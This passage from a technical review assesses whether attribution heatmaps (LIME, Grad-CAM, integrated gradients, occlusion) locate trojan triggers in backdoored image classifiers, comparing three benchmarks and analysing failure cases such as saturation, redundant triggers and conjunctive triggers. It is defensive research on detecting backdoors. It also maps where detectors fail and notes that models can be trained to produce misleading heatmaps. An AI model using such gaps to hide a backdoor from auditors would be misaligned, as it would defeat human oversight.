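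Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME, of the seven methods, could uncover the whole trigger. LIME also led on recovering rate, with the best result in eight of the 18 single-target models and 14 of the 18 multiple-target ones, where it averaged about 97%.

LIME does much less well on overlap with the trigger. Its IoU averages 0.43 over the single-target models, fourth among the seven methods, and 0.34 over the multiple-target models, where only Grad-CAM did worse. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest average in both groups, at 0.51 and 0.53. For triggers of different shapes in the corner of VGG-16's images, LIME recovered every image, but with an IoU of 0.18. If its rectangle contained the whole trigger, the rectangle must have been more than five times as large as the trigger. LIME's success at uncovering triggers therefore came partly from marking a lot of the area outside them.

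Two results for Grad-CAM show that heatmaps with similar overlap scores can differ greatly in how useful they are for removing a trigger. On ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel corner trigger, Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.16 and a recovering rate of 100%. On VGG-16 with a 40-pixel corner trigger, its IoU was 0.17 but its recovering rate was only 13%. Lin and colleagues explain that the highlighted region on ResNet-50 covered the whole trigger and extended beyond it, while the region on VGG-16 was a small spot inside the trigger. Removing the highlighted region would therefore remove the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but leave most of it on VGG-16.

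The recovering difference rose with trigger size, which means the methods left more of the large triggers in place. LIME's recovering rate on VGG-16 fell from 98% for 20-pixel corner triggers to 60% for 60-pixel ones. Occlusion and feature ablation did better with triggers in the corner than at random positions. With 60-pixel triggers on VGG-16, occlusion's IoU was 0.54 in the corner and 0.10 at random positions. Lin and colleagues attribute the effect of position to the fixed steps and groups of pixels that the two methods use. They kept the default settings for every method and acknowledge that other settings might have changed the results.

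Some of the averages also seem to rest on very few images. For triggers of different shapes at random positions, all seven recovering rates are multiples of 1/4 on VGG-16 and of 1/7 on ResNet-50. This suggests averages over four and seven images, so differences between methods in those rows mean little.

Even when a heatmap overlapped the trigger well, the trojan sometimes still worked. In one AlexNet example, the plain gradient found a small trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels outside the rectangle still caused a misclassification. Lin and colleagues took this as a warning about SentiNet and Februus, and Zhou and colleagues' later tests of Februus supported that warning.

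The methods that alter the input were much slower than the gradient methods, and feature ablation took more than 75 seconds on VGG-16.

### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

Lin and colleagues compared the methods only with one another, so their scores do not show whether the best method is any good. Baselines help with this, and *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used two, a blank map and an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The paper was the first version of the work that planted the smiley and strawberry patches, and the final version changed the test considerably.

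In the first version, the researchers ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a library for interpreting neural networks, on a trojaned ResNet-50, using 100 images with patch triggers. They scored each heatmap by its distance from the mask. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but most also lost to the blank map almost every time. Only occlusion frequently beat the blank map.

A heatmap that does worse than a blank map on the distance score may still be useful. For example, a heatmap that marks the patch perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint value of 0.1 would look nearly perfect to a person, yet its mean distance is 0.092, which is worse than the blank map's 0.082. Meanwhile, as Casper and colleagues point out, one bright pixel on the trigger is enough to beat the blank map. They also note that a heatmap can show a viewer that the trigger matters without highlighting all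 of it.

The final version scores heatmaps by their pixel-wise Pearson correlation with the mask and adds a second network, VGG-19, with the same patches. The heatmap that marks the patch perfectly over a uniform haze now scores 1.00, because correlation ignores a uniform background. The blank map drops out because correlation is undefined for a map with no variation, which leaves the edge detector as the only baseline.

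Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others beat it on average, but only modestly: saliency (the plain gradient), feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling, which averages a feature's effect over many random orders of adding features. Integrated gradients, guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were among the methods that did not beat it on average. Casper and colleagues say ten of the 16 methods are based on gradients but name only nine. Five of the six methods that perturb the input beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the nine named gradient methods.

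Casper and colleagues put the result more mildly on their project page, where they say that some methods beat the edge detector, "but not by much", and that the others are not necessarily useless.

The edge detector is a fair baseline because it uses only the image. Its map would be the same for a trojaned network as for a clean one, so any correlation with the trigger's location comes from the image itself. For example, it will highlight a patch with a busy design because the patch has many edges. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of their patches and added noise and colour changes so that the network would not just associate sharp edges with the trigger. This probably made the edge detector's task somewhat harder too. If an attribution method still scores no higher than the edge detector, it gives the defender little that she could not get from the image alone.

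*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for using such a baseline. It argues that attribution scores are driven by how prominent a feature is rather than how much information it carries about the answer. In a typical trojan benchmark, a yellow square or a smiley is both the most conspicuous thing in the image and the thing that decides the output, so a heatmap that highlights it could be responding to either property. A useful check would be to show the same patch to a clean network, where it doesn't decide the output, and see whether the heatmap still highlights it. Xu and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM and saw little change in the heatmaps, but only in a few examples that they judged by eye.

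Scores can also depend on which images are tested. Lin and colleagues excluded images on which the trojan failed. Casper and colleagues say only that their 100 images did not belong to the target class. Two of their four patches were meant to work on a single source class, so on images from other classes, a heatmap that ignored the patch could be correct.

### Restoring clean pixels in order of attribution

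The third benchmark tries to fix the weaknesses of its predecessors, including the one by Lin and colleagues. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, call it BackX. They begin with four criteria that any test of attribution should meet:

- *Functional mapping invariance*: the test must not change the network it is explaining, as retraining does.
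- *Input distribution invariance*: the test must not feed the network images unlike those it learned from, as deleting pixels does.
- *Attribution verifiability*: there must be a known correct answer to compare the heatmap with.
- *Metric sensitivity*: the score must change when the attributions change.

The BackX paper gives its own benchmark 3.5 points out of 4 on these criteria, more than any earlier benchmark. It argues that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction, and that scores based on region overlap are insensitive to differences within the regions.

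BackX starts with a triggered image $\tilde x$ and its clean original $x$. An attribution method scores every pixel for the target class, and the benchmark selects the top $k$ per cent as a mask $S^{(k)}$. It replaces those pixels with the corresponding clean ones:

$$\hat x = \tilde x \odot (1 - S^{(k)}) + x \odot S^{(k)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The benchmark then runs the trojaned network on the recovered image $\hat x$ and repeats the process for larger values of $k$. If the method has ranked the trigger's pixels first, the attack success rate falls quickly. Trigger recall measures the share of the trigger's pixels that the selection includes.

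This resembles the recovering rate of Lin and colleagues, but every method has to restore the same number of pixels, so a method can't score well by drawing a very large rectangle. The restored pixels come from the real image, so the benchmark also leaves no grey holes. However, the network did not see partly restored triggers in training, and Yang and colleagues concede that the benchmark does not perfectly meet this criterion.

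Another score checks how far the network's output moves back towards its original state. Write $S_t$ and $S_y$ for the trojaned network's scores for the target class and the true class. The two fractional changes are

$$\Delta_t = \frac{S_t(\hat x) - S_t(x)}{S_t(\tilde x) - S_t(x)}, \qquad \Delta_y = \frac{S_y(\hat x) - S_y(\tilde x)}{S_y(x) - S_y(\tilde x)}$$

Perfect recovery gives $\Delta_t = 0$ and $\Delta_y = 1$. Suppose the trigger raises the target class's score from 2 to 12 and lowers the true class's score from 9 to 3, and recovery brings them to 4 and 5. Then $\Delta_t$ is 0.2, because the target class keeps a fifth of what it gained, and $\Delta_y$ is 0.33, because the true class regains a third of what it lost. Yang and colleagues combine the two as $\Delta_y^2 + (1 - \Delta_t)^2$, which is 0.75 here and 2 for perfect recovery. They include both terms because a method related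 to adversarial attacks might find pixels that suppress the target class without finding the ones that hid the true class.

The benchmark uses two kinds of trigger: a visible watermark blended into the image, at half strength in the main experiments, and an invisible pattern that a separate encoder network generates for each image. The main test networks are ResNet-18 models for small everyday images (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs and ImageNet. At half strength, the watermark made the trojaned networks output the target class at least 99.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a clean network did so for only 0.8% of triggered images, which is good evidence that the trojan caused nearly all of the successes.

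Yang and colleagues tested nine methods in three groups:

- *Methods based on activation maps*: Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which adds the gradients of the network's bias terms.
- *Gradient methods*: the plain gradient, guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.
- *Integration methods*: integrated gradients and three variants with different baselines or paths (IG-Uniform, AGI and LPI).

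For the watermark, the gradient and integration methods generally beat the activation-map methods. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration methods did best on traffic signs, with integration methods more stable across datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI, which both use altered copies of the input, were best at finding the most important pixels, but AGI was less reliable because it picks classes at random when it builds its altered images. Guided Grad-CAM did much better than plain Grad-CAM.

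With invisible triggers, the gradient and integration methods again did very well, and Grad-CAM was competitive. This is encouraging because there is little evidence on input-specific triggers, but the test did not include ImageNet. Yang and colleagues left it out because the trigger was so weak on large images that restoring random pixels easily removed it. The trigger's fragility may also have made Grad-CAM's rough maps good enough on the smaller images. In every setting, the methods were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's.

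Yang and colleagues also found that making the watermark more visible did not make it easier to locate and sometimes made it harder, and that the share of poisoned training data mattered little. They suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network hardly needs to adjust its weights for it. They conclude that invisible attacks are not necessarily harder to defend against. For defenders, they recommend detailed methods that perturb the input, despite the computation these require, or Grad-CAM refined with pixel-level attributions.

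The recommendation of perturbation seems to refer to methods such as SmoothGrad and AGI, because BackX excludes occlusion and LIME, which Yang and colleagues consider unreliable and computationally demanding. BackX also repairs images with pixels from the clean original, which a defender who receives a triggered photograph does not have. She has to estimate the missing pixels, so the results on attack success are better than she could expect from the same heatmaps.

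### Why the rankings disagree

The three benchmarks support different favourites.

| | Lin and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG-16, ResNet-50, AlexNet | ResNet-50, VGG-19 | Mainly ResNet-18 |
| Triggers | Patches 20 to 60 pixels wide | Picture patches 64 pixels wide | Watermark; invisible input-specific pattern |
| Methods tested | 7 | 16 | 9, without occlusion or LIME |
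| Main scores | Overlap of rectangles; recovery | Pixel correlation with the mask | Attack success and trigger recall as clean pixels return |
| Best results | LIME for recovery, guided Grad-CAM for overlap | Occlusion | Gradient and integration methods |

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the benchmarks tested different methods. BackX left out LIME and occlusion, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the good results for those two methods. The comparison by Lin and colleagues left out integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

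The benchmarks differ in their treatment of guided Grad-CAM, and the scoring may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues drew a rectangle around each heatmap's edges and compared that rectangle with the trigger. If a heatmap marks only the patch's outline, 2 pixels wide, the rectangle matches the patch exactly and the IoU is 1.0. Compared pixel by pixel, the same heatmap has a correlation of 0.34 with the mask. Guided methods tend to produce thin, sharp lines, so the rectangle can raise their scores more than those of a method such as occlusion, which marks whole blocks. Lin and colleagues found that the plain gradient surrounded only the edges of larger triggers on VGG-16.

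Post-processing is another source of disagreement. Many methods give positive values to pixels that support the target class and negative values to pixels that oppose it, and a researcher can keep the signs or take absolute values. Suppose half of the patch's pixels have a value of 1, half have −1, and the rest of the image is zero. Taking absolute values raises the heatmap's correlation with the mask from zero to 1.0. Yang and colleagues found that gradient methods consistently did better with absolute values. The benefit was smaller for integration methods, especially on darker datasets, and Grad-CAM was almost unaffected.

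Casper and colleagues allowed attribution values from −1 to 1. By default, Captum returns absolute values for saliency but signed values for integrated gradients and gradient times input. This difference may partly explain why the plain gradient beat the edge detector while the more elaborate gradient methods did not. Nobody seems to have rerun the comparison with the signs removed.

Researchers must also decide whether to explain a class's raw score or its probability. If $p_t$ is the probability of the target class, its gradient is

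$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t\Big(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

The sum runs over all classes, so a pixel can affect the target class's probability by changing another class's score. In the tench example, pixels on the harvester may receive attribution because they support "harvester", even if they have no effect on the score for "tench". Yang and colleagues found that activation-map methods worked better on probabilities and integration methods on raw scores, and that the choice mattered less as the number of classes grew. However, they describe the setup inconsistently, pairing integration methods with raw scores in the main text and with probabilities in an appendix.

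The type of trigger also matters. Grad-CAM's coarse grid suits a compact patch better than a watermark spread over other features, which helps explain why it did poorly on the watermark in BackX and well in the SentiNet experiments. Occlusion's results are harder to explain. It was the best method for 64-pixel patches in Casper and colleagues' test, but in the other study it did badly with 60-pixel squares at random positions. The difference may be partly due to the covering square, whose size and step the user chooses. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with small features, large features and sets of features, so its first place could depend on how well the square matched their patches.

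A defender choosing a method from these rankings would therefore need to know the likely size and form of the trigger, which is part of what she is trying to find out. Running several methods helps, but they will often disagree, and without a mask she cannot tell which is right.

### Casper's wider case against saliency tools

Besides the poor scores, Casper and colleagues criticize attribution methods for needing an input that already contains the trigger. An engineer who has such inputs can often find the fault without a heatmap by noticing what the misclassified images have in common, such as a smiley in every image that the network classifies as a bullfrog. They think a tool should be competitive, meaning that it should help with something simpler methods cannot do.

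Casper and colleagues also say that attribution's known successes in finding new faults are narrow. Researchers have used it to guide a local search for small changes to a given text that make a language model fail. Methods that synthesize images need no triggered input, and Casper and colleagues argue that they achieve more with less information. Still, even the best single method helped people pick the right trigger out of eight less than half of the time.

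The point about data is hard to dispute when an engineer is auditing a model before use. But a filter like SentiNet receives triggered images one at a time, with no labelled set of failures to compare them with, and has to act before anyone can inspect them. It can also work with a heatmap that would not score especially well against a mask of the trigger, because it tests the proposed region afterwards.

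The benchmark results also count against some tools more than others. Most of the methods that failed to beat the edge detector rely on gradients, while most of those that perturb the input did beat it. Perturbation methods measure how the network responds when part of the image changes, whereas gradients only estimate this. But apart from occlusion, the improvements were modest, so this defence of saliency tools applies mainly to occlusion, an old and simple method.

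BackX gives some support to the gradient methods, at least for watermarks and with carefully chosen signs and outputs. Yang and colleagues chose these settings by checking which worked best against known triggers. This is reasonable for comparing methods at their best, but someone facing an unknown trojan can only reuse the settings and hope they work.

Casper and colleagues used only 12 trojans in their benchmark, four of them patches, and they doubt that a poor result on it is strong evidence that a tool has no value. They also expect planted trojans to be easier to find than ordinary faults, because poisoning creates an unusually strong link between trigger and output. If so, a method that misses a smiley patch is unlikely to do better with a subtler fault.

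None of the three benchmarks compared heatmaps with a person looking at the triggered image. A person would probably locate a visible trigger, such as a smiley on a wallet, better than most of the 16 methods. An attribution method could help when the trigger is an invisible pattern, and BackX's tests on small images are the main evidence so far that it can.

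## Why a heatmap can miss the trigger that decides the output

A low benchmark score does not show why a heatmap missed the trigger. In the toy score $z = a + 8t$, every method attributed eight ninths of the total to the trigger, because $z$ simply adds an object term and a trigger term. Small changes to that sum are enough to make the methods fail, and which methods fail depends on the change.

### Saturation

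Suppose a trojaned network chooses between two classes, and the trigger moves the target class's logit, its raw score before conversion into a probability, from −4 to 12. If $t$ is the strength of the trigger, from 0 to 1, the probability of the target class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -4 + 16t$$

Without the trigger, $p$ is 0.018, and with it $p$ is 0.999994, so the trigger accounts for 0.98 of the probability. The plain gradient measures only the slope at the triggered image, where the probability has levelled off:

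$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p) \approx 0.000006$$

The slope with respect to $t$ is 16 times as large, but still only 0.0001. Integrated gradients from an untriggered baseline adds up the slopes between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ and recovers 0.98, nearly all of it from the first half of the path. Occlusion gives the same value by removing the trigger in one step. A defender can also use the gradient of the logit with respect to $t$, which is 16 everywhere.

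A trigger can still stand out in a heatmap when the gradient is tiny. In the two-class case, the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks every pixel's gradient equally, and software rescales the heatmap before displaying it, so the trigger stays as bright as before relative to the other pixels. The map does fail if rounding reduces the gradient to zero, which happens at a logit of 20, where 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1 and $p(1-p)$ becomes zero.

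A gradient heatmap is more misleading when the part of the network that responds to the trigger levels off and the rest does not. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. If the toy score becomes $z = a + 8f(t)$, with $a = 1$ and $t = 2$, the total is still 9, but the gradients are 1 for the object and 0 for the trigger, so the heatmap shows only the object. Switching from probabilities to logits does not help, because the flat part is inside the network. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero again attributes 1 to the object and 8 to the trigger.

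In BackX, gradient and integration methods located more of the trigger when Yang and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities. Saturation may be part of the reason, but the influence of other classes on the probability could also explain the difference.

Integrated gradients has its own saturation problem. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) splits the path from baseline to image at the point where the logit has made 90% of its total change. In three ImageNet networks, this point came on average between 28% and 49% of the way along the path. The attributions from the rest of the path add up to only a tenth of the change in the logit, but they include large positive and negative values that cancel in the sum. Their overall magnitude was 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the attributions from before the split. Most of the heatmap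 can therefore come from a part of the path where the output hardly changes.

Miglani and colleagues' remedy, Split IG, keeps only the steep stretch of the path. Its maps were less sensitive to noise, and its pixel rankings better matched the pixels' effects on the output. On Inception-v3, the gap between the effects of deleting the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels grew from 0.249 to 0.284. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also addresses saturation along the path. Noise of this kind may be part of why integrated gradients did poorly compared with Casper and colleagues' edge detector, but Miglani and colleagues did not test trojaned networks.

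### Redundancy

Now suppose that an image contains two copies of the trigger and that either one is enough to force the target class. With $t_1$ and $t_2$ equal to 1 when a copy is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is

$$f(t_1, t_2) = t_1 + t_2 - t_1 t_2$$

With both copies in place, $f$ is 1. Covering one copy leaves it at 1, so occlusion scores each copy zero. The gradient is also zero for both, since $\partial f/\partial t_1 = 1 - t_2 = 0$. Neither method marks either copy, even though the trigger fully determines the output.

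Shapley values avoid this because they average over both orders of adding the copies. Whichever copy is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives one half. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives each copy one half.

A single patch can also be redundant, meaning that part of it is enough to activate the trojan. In Lin and colleagues' AlexNet example, a few leftover trigger pixels still caused a misclassification. A covering square 16 pixels wide hides only a sixteenth of a patch 64 pixels wide. If the rest still activates the trojan, the output does not change wherever the square goes, and the occlusion map is blank over the patch. A square as large as the patch would reveal it. This effect of square size may be one reason occlusion did so well in one benchmark and so badly in another.

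Covering regions two at a time also reveals a pair of copies, but the number of runs grows quickly. The 196 squares that tile a 224-pixel image form 19,110 pairs, and three copies would require triples. Computing Shapley values takes no fewer runs. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that adding the 10,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 image in one order takes 10,000 runs, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. Many of those runs also use partly assembled images unlike anything in the training data. Treating each of the 196 squares as one feature reduces 100 random orders to 19,600 runs.

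Adding a region to a clean image takes much less work than removing it from the triggered one. When the triggered image contains two copies of the trigger, each works alone, so pasting either onto a clean image forces the target class. In published work, Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing this redundancy, using faces with two or three complete triggers, but they measured how many attacks survived, not how the heatmap scores were divided between the copies. Direct measurements of that division seem to be missing.

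### Conjunction

The strawberry patch of Casper and colleagues was meant to work only on wolves. If $s$ is 1 when the image shows the source class and $t$ is 1 when it contains the trigger, the output is

$$f(t, s) = t \times s$$

Covering the strawberry lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does covering the wolf, so occlusion gives each of them 1. Integrated gradients from zero gives each one half:

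$$\int_0^1 s(u)\,du = \int_0^1 u\,du = \frac{1}{2}$$

The heatmap is accurate in a sense, since the network needs both the wolf and the planted patch. But a viewer expects to see a wolf in a picture of a wolf, and the scores don't distinguish it from the patch.

The equal split also depends on the form of the function. For $f = t^3 s$, integrated gradients gives the trigger three quarters and the object one quarter, although this function, like $ts$, equals 1 when both features are present and 0 when either is absent. For any product of powers, it divides the output in proportion to the exponents. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that integrated gradients is the only attribution method that behaves this way on products and satisfies a continuity condition. Sundararajan and colleagues give a related example in which the output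 is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns everything to the input with value 1, whereas Shapley values give each input one half. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

The table sets the two-feature cases side by side. "Insertion" means adding one feature to an input that has neither.

| Score for each feature | Either is enough | Both are needed |
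|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Insertion | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical scores to networks that behave in opposite ways. Occlusion and insertion tell them apart, but each misses the trigger in one of the two cases. A defender who already has two candidate regions can settle the matter with four runs of the network, by calculating

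$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The result is −1 when either feature is enough, 1 when both are needed, and 0 when their effects simply add up.

This calculation still does not reveal which of two necessary features is the trigger. To find out, the defender can paste each region onto clean images and count the changed predictions separately for each class. The strawberry would change few predictions overall but most of those for wolves. The clean images must include wolves, but 100 photographs drawn from ImageNet's 1,000 classes may well contain none. The defender can also run integrated gradients from a baseline that shows the same wolf without the strawberry. The trigger then receives an attribution of 1 and the wolf 0, because the wolf does not change along the path.

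A detector can become much less accurate when the output depends on both the trigger and the source class. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) used attributions on clean images, rather than heatmaps of triggered ones, to decide whether TrojAI models were trojaned. The detector's AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two source classes, and 0.55, close to guessing, when it worked on one. Sikka, Sur and colleagues explain that the internal shortcut from trigger to target class becomes easier to see as the attacker poisons more classes.

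The other result, from *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), concerns trojans in networks that answer questions about pictures. These trojans activate only when a small patch appears in the picture and a particular word appears in the question. Methods that search for a trigger in only the picture or only the text achieved an AUC of about 0.6 at identifying the trojaned models. The planted patch has no effect without the word, so a search over patches alone cannot detect it, as in the insertion row of the table. When Sur and colleagues searched for the patch and the word together, the AUC rose to 0.92.

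### Spread

A colour filter causes a simpler problem by spreading its effect over too many pixels. If a filter acts equally on all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, each pixel accounts for 0.00002 of the effect. With a square patch 64 pixels wide, each pixel in the patch would account for 0.00024, about twelve times as much, and the pixels outside it would account for none. The filter's heatmap is uniform, so no region stands out.

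Rescaling can then draw attention to something irrelevant. Suppose the filter accounts for 98% of the effect and a dog's nose, 20 by 20 pixels, accounts for the other 2%. Each pixel of the nose receives 0.00005 from the nose's share and 0.00002 from the filter's, or 0.00007 in total, while every other pixel receives 0.00002. The heatmap would show a bright nose on a dim background, and the viewer would reasonably conclude that the network was relying on the nose.

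Switching between gradients, occlusion and Shapley values does not help a defender find a colour-filter trigger, because the scores are correct but dividing the image into pixels is unhelpful. The defender can instead treat the colour balance of the whole image as one feature, neutralize it, and see whether the prediction changes. This takes a single run, but she must already suspect a colour filter, since the test would not detect a trigger that warps the image.

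Filters are also harder to detect with methods that do not use heatmaps. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), whose method looks for unusual weights in a network's final layer, separated TrojAI models with polygon triggers very clearly from clean ones, but describes Instagram filters as a more complicated attack because they alter every feature of the image. The detector of Sikka and colleagues had an AUC of 0.83 for polygons and 0.65 for filters. Detailed heatmaps may still work on some triggers that are spread across the image, since some methods handled BackX's invisible triggers well on small images.

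Examining a network's internals may work better than attributing its output to parts of the input. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in the image, in the network's internal representations and in its parameters. Triggers made by warping the image or reducing its range of colours left little trace in the image, mixed traces in the representations, and mixed to large traces in the parameters. The paper did not test heatmaps, and some of its measurements compared triggered inputs with clean ones, so the results do not show that a defender with only a downloaded model would find the trojan.

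### Dependence on the baseline

The untriggered baseline worked well in the saturation and conjunction examples because we knew what the input looked like without its trigger. A defender usually doesn't know this and has to choose a substitute baseline, such as a black image.

A trigger with two pixels, one white and one black, shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the network responds to the contrast between them with the score $S = 8(x_1 - x_2)$, where white is 1 and black is 0. The triggered input has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so its score is 8.

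| Baseline for both pixels | Attribution to the white pixel | Attribution to the black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 8 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| White (1) | 0 | 8 |

All three rows come from the same network and image, and each adds up to 8. But a pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, so a black baseline would mark only the white squares of a black-and-white chequered patch. A defender who removed the marked pixels would leave the black squares, which might still trigger the backdoor.

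Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's own score is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. All the baselines in the table pass this check, so it can't be used to choose between them. A defender can average the maps from several baselines, which would mark both pixels here. Another option is to fill in a suspected region with plausible content, as Februus does, and use the repaired image as the baseline, but this only works if the defender suspected the right region. Occlusion has a similar weakness, because covering a grey trigger with a grey square changes nothing.

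The choice of baseline affects measured results too. Yang and colleagues found that recalibrating attributions with selected reference images consistently improved the four integration methods they applied it to, on all three datasets. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared a baseline that set every feature to its average with one that used the minimum. Attributions using the average were generally worse at predicting how a network would respond to changes in its input, but both were often close to guessing. They add that identifying the right baseline in advance requires strong knowledge of the data and the model.

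### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues also ask whether any amount of care with such methods could make them reliable. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

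A method is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the same score as it would if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The question is whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the model behaves when one feature changes within some distance of its present value. For example, she may want to know whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether the output depends on it at all. Write *sensitivity* for the chance that she recognizes one of two behaviours when it is present, and *specificity* for the chance that she recognizes the other, each in the worst case over all models with that behaviour. The main theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

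$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If an analyst recognizes the first behaviour 90% of the time, she can recognize the second at most 10% of the time. She would do equally well by ignoring the model and flipping a coin weighted 90% towards the first behaviour.

Three models, each with one feature, illustrate the proof. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A rises from 0 to 1 by the midpoint, then stays flat. Model B stays at 0 until the midpoint, then rises to 1 at the input and keeps rising. Model C climbs to 2 at the midpoint, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. A complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in all three, since that is the difference between the outputs at 1 and 0. Yet increasing the feature slightly from 1 has no effect in A, raises the output in B and lowers it in C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can combine any behaviour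 near the input with any attribution score, because the function can bend as needed between the baseline and the input.

The proof assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes in question, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces. The second assumption holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, whose behaviour attribution identifies correctly.

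The theorem compares the worst models that a rich class can contain, which training may rarely produce, so it does not prove that most heatmaps are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems on average. For a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the true slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

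Those image tests are only loosely related to finding a trigger. Bilodeau and colleagues used clean networks and tested changes to single pixels, ten sampled from each image, whereas a trojan makes a network respond strongly to a whole patch. A defender also usually wants to know what would happen if the patch were absent. The theorem does not cover that question when "absent" means set to the baseline value, because it concerns a range that does not contain the whole baseline. The two-feature table shows that complete methods can still fail to answer it, since a feature can score one half whether removing it changes the output completely or not at all.

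The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM or occlusion, which are not complete, meaning their scores need not add up to the change in the model's output. Occlusion scores added up to 0 for two redundant triggers and to 2 for the conjunction, when the true change was 1 in both cases. Methods the theorem does not cover can still be unreliable. Worst cases also deserve more weight for trojans than for ordinary errors, because the attacker may have chosen the model, and models can be trained to produce misleading heatmaps.

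Bilodeau and colleagues also prove two positive results. First, the plain gradient correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, though this helps little with a trigger that someone adds or removes whole. Second, running the model on enough altered inputs directly shows whether the output depends on a feature, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time without false alarms.

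The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could apply this exhaustive search to a patch of 4,096 pixels. Occlusion and the paste test also use altered inputs, but far fewer, because they change whole regions at once. Bilodeau and colleagues observe that it remains unclear which tasks the more efficient methods of this kind provably solve.

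## Judging a model from its heatmaps when the trigger is unknown

An auditor of a downloaded model usually has some clean images but none that contain the trigger, and she doesn't know whether the trigger is a yellow square, a sepia tone, or something else. She can still compute heatmaps for the clean images and look for anything odd. This works only if the trojan changes those heatmaps and she can recognize the change.

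### Comparing a suspect with normal models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether such changes exist. They gave the auditor 12 normal models for comparison, which an auditor would seldom have in practice. All 12 were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with the same settings except for the random seed.

The researchers compared these with 24 anomalous ResNet-50s. Ten had what they called stark anomalies, which usually lower ordinary accuracy. These ten were trained on noisy images, on images altered to make the network misclassify them (adversarial training), or on images with changed textures. The other 14 had subtle anomalies. Six contained trojans, four were trained on images with the class number printed in the corner, three on images that left out one class, and one on photographs with blurred faces. The trojaned models lost at most one percentage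 point of accuracy on clean images but misclassified nearly every triggered one.

Four of the five methods tested were attribution methods. The fifth, Caricatures, creates a new image that activates a chosen layer of the network in the same pattern as the original image does.

Write $z$ for the suspect model's heatmap of an image and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the normal models' heatmaps of the same image. The anomaly score is

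$$A = \frac{\text{average of } d(z, z_i) \text{ over the normal models}}{\text{average of } d(z_i, z_j) \text{ over pairs of normal models}}$$

where $d$ is a distance designed to match human judgements of how different two pictures look. If the suspect's heatmap is 0.30 away from the normal ones on average, and the normal ones are 0.25 apart, the score is 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary ImageNet images. They counted a model as detected if its average was higher than that of all 12 normal models.

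| Anomaly | Models | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
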